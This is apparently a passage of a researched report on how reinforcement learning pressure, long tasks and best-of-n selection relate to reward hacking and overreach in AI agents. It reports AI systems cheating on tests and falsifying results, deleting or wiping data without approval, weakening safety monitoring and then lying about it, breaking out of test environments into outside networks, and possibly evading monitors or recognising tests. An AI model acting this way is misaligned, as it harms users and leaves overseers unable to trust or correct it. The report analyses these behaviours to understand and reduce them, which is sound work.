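The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same runs. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

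METR estimates that the doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is roughly a sevenfold increase each year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold. Growth from 2019 through 2025 was slower, at a little less than two doublings a year, or just under fourfold, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

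The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. METR estimates how long tasks take humans from successful attempts alone. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The doubling time might still change if stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, a bias that could not be tested with the data.

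METR also has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and METR (2026) noted in March that none takes more than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the table's figure of 12 hours is very rough.

Each doubling of the time horizon is also not an equal step in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth took little improvement in ability, but models have since passed the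 2-to-30-minute range.

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

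A time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. A sevenfold longer horizon does not necessarily mean seven times as many actions.

Training attempts have also become longer, as far as published figures show. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro averaged at least twelve times as many tokens per attempt as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did at the end of its training run. The comparison is loose because R1-Zero solved self-contained problems, while Pro worked mostly on programming projects.

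### One score for thousands of actions

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not that token helped. Working out which actions contributed to a result, called credit assignment, gets harder as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent is repairing a program when the disk fills up. In eight of 16 attempts, it deletes another user's files to make room. Five of those eight attempts pass the final test, compared with three of the eight without the deletion. Since half of all attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 1 and each failure an advantage of −1. The deletion therefore receives positive credit five times and negative credit three times, so training makes it more common. The test covers only the program, so the reward doesn't depend on who owned the files.

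A harmful step doesn't gain simply by appearing in a successful attempt. If the deletion had no effect on the result, it would appear in failures as often as in successes, and the credits would cancel on average. For a single yes-or-no choice, the average push toward taking the step is proportional to

q × (1 − q) × (s₁ − s₀)

where q is the probability that the model takes the step, s₁ is the success rate when it does and s₀ the success rate when it doesn't. The amount of harm appears nowhere in this formula. Training encourages a harmful step that helps the score, discourages one that hurts the score, and on average leaves the rest alone.

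Longer tasks give a weaker training signal about each action because the result depends on so many others. Suppose a step raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. An experimenter would need about 400 attempts, half with the step and half without, for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the step changed the rate by only one percentage point, the experimenter would need about 40,000. RL doesn't run this test, but it learns from equally noisy results, and Xiaomi used 16 attempts per problem. RL can therefore reinforce a bad step by chance for a while, and a mildly counterproductive one can survive a long time.

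Habits that recur across many tasks, such as rereading the instructions or working out what a grader rewards, get a much clearer training signal because the noise averages out.

Developers can reward progress along the way instead of waiting for the final result. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards on a travel-planning task. The agent looks up flights, hotels and other information with six tools, then writes an itinerary. The itinerary has to follow commonsense rules, such as being consistent and inventing nothing, and meet requirements such as a budget. Training had no reference penalty. The rewards included one for complete success only, one with extra credit for each check a plan passed, and one with extra credit only for passing a whole group of checks.

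| 7-billion-parameter model | Complete success | Followed all commonsense rules | Average on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 19.7% | 33.1% | 41.9% |
| Reward for success only | 60.9% | 78.3% | 38.7% |
| Credit for whole groups of checks | 58.9% | 89.8% | 42.9% |
| Credit for every check | 62.8% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that rewarding success alone is not the best choice. In the success column, the evidence for that is weak. With 1,000 test tasks, a gap of two points between two models is about what chance would produce. (For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, a reward that began with detailed credit and moved to success only did best, again by small margins.)

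The gap in rule-following is much larger. A plan that breaks a commonsense rule can't count as a success, so the extra violations under the success-only reward all come from failed plans. An agent rewarded only for success gets no credit for behaving sensibly in an attempt that is going to fail anyway, and on hard tasks most attempts may fail.

Detailed credit has drawbacks too. The reward for every check produced the lowest average on the other question sets, five points below the model's average before RL. Partial credit can also reinforce a rare sequence of unwanted actions one step at a time, as in the earlier example of five unusual choices.

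The fine-tuning examples for this task averaged only about nine tool calls, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks with thousands. In the September 2026 podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers who train models whether long-horizon RL will lead to human-level AI. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, and Charlie O'Neill leads model training at Baseten.

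*我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese news summary of the discussion, reports two reasons Millidge gave for why RL works better than people expected a year earlier. The first is that training on synthetic reasoning before RL already brings a model about 80% of the way to its final state. The second is the earlier argument that RL can work with very little information because nearly all of it concerns success. This second reason is more convincing for a short answer than for a long task, where one bit has to cover far more decisions.

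O'Neill said that success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during training. Such jumps look like smooth progress when averaged over dozens of tasks. He also pointed to "horizon generalization", which apparently means that skills learned on tasks of one length carry over to longer ones. If so, developers could get agents that can attempt week-long tasks without training on such tasks, but they would have no training record of how those agents behave over a week.

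The three also saw obstacles. Schulman said progress keeps stalling where models have poor judgment or "can't check themselves well enough." Millidge thought it possible, though unlikely, that models would master every task people build for them and still do poorly in the real world. He also thought a system improving itself would have to set its own goals, judge the results and set new goals without going off track, which may be harder for AI than for people.

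### Small risks over many actions

The earlier arithmetic about unintended acts also applies to agents in use. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of crossing a boundary, such as opening a file that the user put off limits, the chance of at least one crossing in n actions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 2% for 20 actions and 86% for 2,000. Even if training halved the rate per action, a task ten times as long would still be riskier than before.

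Real actions are not independent. Most tasks may give a model no reason to misbehave, while a few repeatedly block it, for example with locked files. The right-hand column below keeps the average risk at 0.1% per action but puts all of it in one task in ten, where it is 1% per action.

| Actions in the task | Risk spread evenly | Risk concentrated in a tenth of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 2% |
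| 200 | 18% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 10% |

The average number of crossings per task is the same in both columns, two for every 2,000 actions. In the concentrated case, nine in ten tasks have none and the rest have about 20 each.

METR's results suggest that success clusters by task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every run, it would succeed in all six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Whether an agent crosses a boundary probably depends on the situation in a similar way, although crossing a boundary is different from failing a task. If so, the 86% figure is too high for a typical long task and far too low for a few, and a developer who tests an agent on ordinary tasks could miss those few.

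Agents can also undo mistakes. If an agent noticed and reversed nine in ten crossings, the chance of at least one lasting crossing over 2,000 equally risky actions would fall from 86% to 18%. Reversal works for a misplaced file, but not for a message already sent.

Breaking one rule may also make an agent more likely to break another. If the persona selection model is right, an agent infers its character partly from the text in its context. After a thousand actions, the agent has written most of that text itself, so an early violation would be some evidence that this Assistant breaks rules.

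The same arithmetic applies to teams of agents. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour work, because many people could do them in parallel. But dividing the work among agents doesn't change the chance that something goes wrong somewhere, because a hundred agents taking 20 actions each have as many chances to cross a boundary as one agent taking 2,000.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

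A user can also apply optimization pressure without training, by having a model make many attempts and keeping the one that scores highest, for example on a programmer's test suite. The model doesn't change, but the answers the user sees no longer follow its usual distribution.

There is an exact limit on how far this moves them. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than some particular answer. Keeping the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n attempts could produce it and all the others must score lower. The average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers is the KL divergence from the model's usual behavior, and it comes to

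ln n − (n − 1)/n

when no two answers tie, and to less when some do. Now return to the exploit from the first section, which the model uses once in 1,000 attempts and which outscores everything else:

| Attempts | Largest possible KL divergence | Chance that the exploit appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | Over 99.9% |

The exploit always gets the highest score, so the last column also shows how often the user receives it. Picking the best of 100 attempts produces the exploit about as often as full training with a β of 0.1 did in the earlier example. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, but a divergence of 5.9 is enough to make a one-in-a-thousand answer the usual one.

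Selecting at every step can change an agent's behavior far more than selecting among finished attempts. If an agent drafts four versions of each action and carries out the highest-scoring one, its behavior can shift by at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence per action, or 12.7 over 20 actions. A user choosing among complete attempts would need about 900,000 of them to reach the same limit. Over 2,000 actions the limit is above 1,200, which is too high to constrain behavior in practice. The actual shift depends on how sharply the scores distinguish the four drafts, and on whether a high-scoring action helps with the task.

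Developers can also search among versions of a model. According to 张, O'Neill said that Cursor tests the latest version of its Composer model on an internal benchmark every five hours, then releases it if the score has improved and discards it if not. This protects users against bad updates that the benchmark detects, but any flaw in the benchmark also affects which versions reach users, up to 33 times a week.

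### When more computing keeps helping

Models can also use extra computing in a single attempt by reasoning for longer. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that benefit only up to the amount of computing they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. He calls the second case compute extrapolation. If a developer trains a model with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, the model will do better with a million tokens than with 100,000 only if it is of the second kind.

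Tillman sets the training limit N so that tasks using no more than N each account for 99% of training computation, which keeps one unusually long task from deciding which kind a model is. He describes extrapolation by two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the ratio of the gains beyond N to the gains that the trend below N would have predicted. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points below N and 5 points beyond it, the slope is 0.5. With a ceiling of 20, computation beyond N could then add about 6.5 points.

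Tillman thinks the earliest reasoning models, such as o1 and R1, did not extrapolate, and that developers began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects the ceiling to be highest in work where partial progress is easy to recognize, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers don't reveal how much computation each training task used.

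Compute extrapolation would matter for safety because the developer never scored the extra reasoning in training. If training stops at a million tokens per task and a customer pays for a hundred million, no grader has penalized anything the model does in the last 99 million. Tillman adds that compute extrapolation makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for, since a tester with a modest budget may never see what a richer user would get.

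Ordinary RL can also have the opposite effect. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters, with GRPO and a fixed limit on the length of each attempt. An attempt that reached the limit without an answer earned nothing. They then tested the models on AIME, the mathematics competition, with much higher limits. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens:

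| Token limit in testing | Before RL | After RL on hard problems | After RL on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | 2.8% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | 20.7% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% |

RL on hard problems greatly improved the model's score at the token limit used in training, but at 64,000 tokens the trained model scored 22 points lower than the original. All 18 main runs, across three models, showed this reversal. The trained model used little of the extra allowance, averaging about 6,000 tokens at the highest limit, compared with 27,000 for the original.

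The cause seems to be that training cut off some attempts. Long reasoning on hard problems often reached the limit and scored zero, so the model learned to reason briefly on all problems. Reasoning on easy problems seldom reached the limit, and the model trained on them kept most of its ability to use more tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on artificially shortened reasoning had the same effect as RL, while fine-tuning on naturally short reasoning did not.

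Making the trained model continue by deleting its answer and adding the word "Wait" did not restore the general ability it had lost through training on the reward. Stronger KL regularization, which penalizes departures from a reference model, preserved more of that ability, but it again reduced performance on the training task, with smaller gains near the training limit.

The damage was much smaller on other subjects. On a set of graduate-level science questions and a programming benchmark, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored only one or two points below the original at 64,000 tokens. On the programming problems it used less than a quarter as many tokens. A developer selling access to a model might accept that trade-off.

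These results do not contradict Tillman, because Zavidnyi and colleagues deliberately set limits below what the models usually needed, and a developer with more money can set higher ones. But the results show that compute extrapolation is not automatic. Whether extra reasoning keeps adding pressure in deployment depends on training details that developers may have chosen to save money and that outsiders rarely see.

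A low limit on how much a model can gain from longer reasoning also does little to restrain optimization pressure, because it applies only to a single attempt. When longer reasoning stops helping, a user can still run the model a thousand times and keep the best result.

### Agents in real work

Benchmarks may exaggerate how long a task people can hand over to AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-implied horizons for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on September 1, 2026, the benchmark trend implies 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

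The benchmark side of this comparison is extrapolated from a general index of AI ability rather than measured directly by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could finish. If a quarter of the tasks at a company failed for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password, no model could reach 80% at any length. Naam discusses both objections. Even so, METR's own findings point the same way. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

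When agents are reliable only on short tasks, people have a practical reason to check on them often, but this doesn't limit what agents do between checks. An agent can take 2,000 actions on a task and fail, with as many chances to cross a boundary as if it had succeeded. A rising time horizon also doesn't show that people are giving agents more freedom, which depends on how long sessions run, what agents may do without asking, and how many work at once.

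Permissions restrain an agent regardless of what it learned in training. An agent without a password can't log in, however much reward it earned for doing so in training, and an agent that works on a copy of the files can't damage the originals. If such limits blocked nine in ten of the crossings in the earlier calculation, the risk over 2,000 actions would fall from 86% to 18%, as it would if the agent corrected nine in ten of its mistakes. Unlike correction, blocking also works for actions nobody can undo.

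Human approval is harder to use for long tasks. At ten seconds each, approving 2,000 actions would take more than five and a half hours, and few people would read the last thousand carefully. If only 40 of the actions can do serious harm, approving just those takes less than seven minutes. But this depends on sorting the actions correctly beforehand, and an agent that looks for unusual routes may find a harmful one through actions that need no approval.

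Monitoring depends more on how a model was trained than permissions do. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's extensive monitoring of agents inside the company had brought incidents to light. But it warned that if future models show far fewer problems, they may have learned to evade the monitor, as the agents in Baum's analysis have reason to do. Permissions can also fail if the software that enforces them has a flaw. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one of its tasks.

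## Whether cheating and overreach rise with optimization pressure

If RL is weakening models' restraints, then models that go through more of it should cheat more and exceed the authority their users gave them more often. A fair test would vary only the amount of RL and keep the model's ability and its opportunities to cheat the same. Ability matters because a model that programs better can find exploits that a worse one can't. Experiments that follow one model through training come closest to this test. Comparisons between successive products control these factors less well, and counts of incidents control them least.

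### Pushing too hard on a flawed reward

Before reasoning models existed, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how training too hard on an imperfect reward makes a language model's answers worse, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimized a language model against the imitations. As optimization continued, the imitation's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

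Simple curves fit the results well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When the language model makes many attempts and keeps the one that scores highest, the true reward is

R = d × (a − b × d)

and when RL trains the model, it is

R = d × (a − b × log d)

where a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly exploitation of errors eats into it. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the true reward is a²/(4b). Halving b therefore doubles the best true reward a developer can reach, and lets the model move four times as far in KL before quality starts to fall. For the RL curve, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, true reward peaks at a divergence of about 20 and is back to its starting level at about 148.

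Two of the findings bear on today's dispute. The true score of a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as that of a model with 1.2 billion, and the gap between apparent and true scores was almost the same, so the more capable model did not exploit the reward more. The reference penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

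*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The curves show that more optimization eventually does harm when the grader is flawed. But each combination of grader and task has its own curve, so these results can't establish whether current training on programming tests has passed the peak.

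### Following a model through RL

Newer experiments measure cheating directly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often three open models cheated before training, after fine-tuning, and after RL in an environment that allowed cheating. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the hacking rate rose from 4% before training to 41% after RL for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of the rise came from fine-tuning, but RL added to it in all three models.

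More RL doesn't always lead to more cheating. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), training on an easy set of programming problems produced less hacking than training on harder ones. Doubling the run on the easy problems from 400 to 800 steps left the hacking rate almost unchanged, so the low rate wasn't just due to too little training.

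In the previous section's formula for a single yes-or-no choice, the push toward cheating is proportional to how much cheating raises the success rate. If cheating always succeeds, and honest work succeeds 90% of the time on an easy problem but 10% of the time on a hard one, the push is nine times as strong on the hard problem. This suggests that the push toward cheating grows when developers need harder problems to keep improving their models.

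Teaching a model good values before RL may not stop it from cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment in which the open model gpt-oss-20b received character training, then RL on programming tasks where it could cheat. The character training did not prevent the model from cheating on new tasks. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, had left this situation untested. But many of the new tasks had tests that contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. A model that cheats on such tasks might still work honestly when it can pass that way.

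There is also some evidence that cheating goes with unusual changes to the model's weights. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs that led to hacking than in clean runs. Confining the updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed hacking on mathematics problems.

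### Whether RL teaches a model to follow its grader

The best evidence from a leading company's own training comes from the test of grader preferences that Apollo Research and OpenAI developed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied it to four copies of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run without safety training. They fine-tuned each copy separately on two opposed sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The difference in a copy's code between the two conditions shows whose preference it follows.

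The documents have to describe a conflict. In early trials, when they described only one authority's preference, models tended to treat the other authorities as having the same preference.

Quotation marks make a suitable test because any copy of o3 can write either kind, so better programming skill can't explain why a later copy follows the grader more. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the copies sided with the grader more as RL went on, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Behavior changed much less over the run when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so the shift toward the grader is unlikely to be simply the result of later copies absorbing the documents better.

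Højmark and colleagues then used the same method to study honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Copy of o3 | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 2 |
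| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before the fine-tuning, the late copy by default already broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case, when it believed that the grader cared only about completing the task.

The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Overt signs changed little. In tests meant to bring out this behavior, the early and late copies both reasoned about the grader in about 30% of transcripts. These results come from one run, without the safety training that developers give the models they release. The replication on Olmo 3 showed no such shift, perhaps because that model went through much less RL.

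Still, the finding resembles the general interest in what graders want that Greenblatt described, and another company's model shows hints of the same interest. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, which suggests that the model was using that representation to score well.

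A comparison of two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining also suggests that RL increases cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that they could complete either honestly or by taking shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained mostly by fine-tuning, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, took them in 13.9%. In one run, R1-Zero was asked to train and evaluate a small machine learning model, and it submitted invented accuracy scores and an empty model file.

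R1-Zero and V3 differ in all their later training, so R1-Zero may cheat more partly because it lacks V3's fine-tuning on good examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also trained with RL, took no shortcuts, so RL alone doesn't determine the cheating rate. But Thaman found that models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, as the argument about easy and hard problems predicts.

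### When cheating spreads

Models that learn to cheat on programming tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a study of a model that learned to hack its reward during RL on programming tasks like those Anthropic uses in production. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, says that learning to cheat drastically increased other bad behavior. The model deceived people, interfered with monitoring and sabotaged safety research. Training on human preferences then removed this behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

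Changing the instructions had a larger effect. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still cheats in training, but it seems to learn something different from it. The persona selection model would explain this the same way it explains the experiments with insecure code, because cheating with permission is not evidence that the Assistant is dishonest. Rogero cautions that the method has gaps and that researchers have a poor understanding of why it works.

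If this is right, two developers could see the same hacking rate in training and end up with very different models, so the rate alone would be a poor guide to how dangerous each model is.

How far cheating spreads also varies by model. Redwood Research trained two open models to cheat on programming tests, and Højmark and colleagues then measured how much each model followed grader preferences on short programming tasks. The average effect of reversing those preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

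### From one model to the next

Developers change many things between models, so comparing successive releases can't isolate the effect of RL. But it can show whether optimization pressure is increasing cheating and overreach more than developers' corrections are reducing them. OpenAI publishes some of the most useful comparisons because it runs old and new models on the same tasks.

Overreach increased from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the final turn. Sol more often did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. OpenAI saw a similar increase in real use inside the company. In one case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines, but Sol couldn't find them and wiped three others without asking. METR also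 detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

Sol improved on some measures. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, it misrepresented whether it had finished its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and hid its uncertainty 10% less often.

The next model reversed most of the rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Sol with Astra, which came out in September 2026:

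| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious unwanted actions in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Harmful or unauthorized outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked an off-limits target when stuck on a very hard problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data in Apollo Research's test | 36% | 0.17% |

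The fall from 73 to 34 is much larger than chance would produce. OpenAI built the tests with the warnings and the safety reviewer only after finishing Astra's training, so Astra could not have learned them in advance. Astra did worse than Sol in one category, searching more often for passwords and other credentials. With the default user instructions, which tell the model when to ask for approval, the gap on office tasks narrows to 8.0% versus 3.0%.

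These results are hard to reconcile with a steady rise in misbehavior. OpenAI attributes them to changes ranging from the pretraining data to how it grades attempts during RL, which supports the view that better controls can outweigh growing pressure. OpenAI doesn't say how much RL either model received.

Some of the improvement may come from weaker detection. OpenAI judged the coding tasks by reading each model's reasoning, and it reports that Astra's reasoning is shorter and reveals less about misbehavior. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 and 85, so there would be almost no improvement. Weaker detection can't explain the whole table, because a test that looks for an unauthorized purchase or an attack on a forbidden target doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

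Astra also recognizes tests more often. In the coding simulation, its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among tasks where neither model mentioned it, Astra still took 57% fewer serious actions than Sol, but a model can recognize a test without writing that down. For this reason, Apollo Research said the low rates of misbehavior it found in a model this aware of being tested were not substantial evidence either way.

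The simulation would also miss habits that build up over a long session of Astra's own work, because Astra produced only the last turn of a conversation that other models had written.

Comparisons across companies show no clear trend. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally hacked more. The exceptions were GPT models in the first study, by Cursor, and Claude models in the second. A third study, of long programming tasks, found that more capable models hacked less.

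Published comparisons also leave out models that fail. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. So the models OpenAI trained did not improve steadily after Sol, even if the ones it released did. The decision shows that careful developers can still train a bad model, though testing can stop it from reaching users.

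### Incidents and what a count of them can show

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI tested a group of agents on their cybersecurity skills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agents worked together to cheat and that staff didn't notice for weeks. The agents got onto the internet, escaped again after a cleanup, and eventually broke into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company.

According to Rogero, OpenAI kept training the models during this period, so successful break-ins may have earned reward and become more likely. After the attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger RL runs for longer while it set stricter safety requirements for them, and restarted one large run on August 28.

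By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported that month. Most dated from May or June. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

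These cases show that serious overreach happens, but they provide little evidence on whether it is becoming more common per task, partly because OpenAI disclosed incidents late and left some out. The cases it published into October had mostly happened months earlier, so a run of announcements doesn't mean that misbehavior increased at that time. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes an undisclosed case in which agents took over a German wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had not disclosed it because it considered the case "similar to the ones we'd shared."

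In September, OpenAI was drafting its own rules for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover these incidents. METR's public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, relies mostly on what companies disclose, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe cases that nobody reported or caught.

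Detection has changed too. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with software tools, including in training. If a company used to monitor a fifth of its agents' work and now monitors all of it, it would find five times as many incidents even if the agents behaved the same. People also give agents far more work than they did a year earlier. An agent that tries to break into another company's network makes the news only if it is skilled enough to succeed, so an older model with the same tendency would have left only a failed command in a log.

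How often models reward hack depends on the environment as well as the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put seven leading agents into data analysis tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The highest rate in Thaman's tasks was 13.9%, and Xiaomi confirmed hacks in under 2% of MiMo-V2.6's training attempts. These figures aren't comparable with one another. When Thaman closed off the shortcuts in the same tasks, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models succeeded as often as before.

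The wording of a task also affects how often models cheat, in ways that are hard to predict. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking the model to use methods that the task's designer likely intended raised the rate to 95%.

Cheating and overreach can appear to be growing just because models are used more, detection is better or disclosure is fuller. A real increase can also go unnoticed if models recognize tests or their reasoning reveals less. Only experiments within a single training run avoid most of these problems, and they show an increase where cheating earns reward.

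### Persistence and optimization

OpenAI attributes much of the overreach to excessive persistence in its models. It suspects that Sol's rise in serious actions came partly from greater persistence, especially at the highest reasoning settings and under instructions that stress persistence. ABC News reported that on October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

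"Benign" refers to the over-persistent agent's motive, which is to do what the user asked, with no hidden goal. That is reassuring for anyone worried about a deliberate takeover, but the behavior is still strong optimization for the task. Heavy training on task success should produce agents that put finishing the job above everything the user left unsaid. The motive also doesn't change the harm to the user whose machines Sol wiped.

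Persistence and following a grader call for different remedies. An agent that is trying to help but misjudges its authority should stop when someone states the limit clearly. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested this with Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet access more explicitly. Most of that overreach therefore seems to depend on unclear permission. An agent that follows its grader might ignore the same instruction if it believed only the result would count. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid methods reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they recognized as invalid.

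Users find it hard to set clear limits in ordinary work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of users' first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project. A useful agent has to go beyond the literal request, so developers can't remove overreach just by training agents to do only what they are told.

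One of the October cases also fits the explanation poorly. The agent weakened the monitoring and then falsely denied it, and persistence at the user's task doesn't obviously explain why it would lie.
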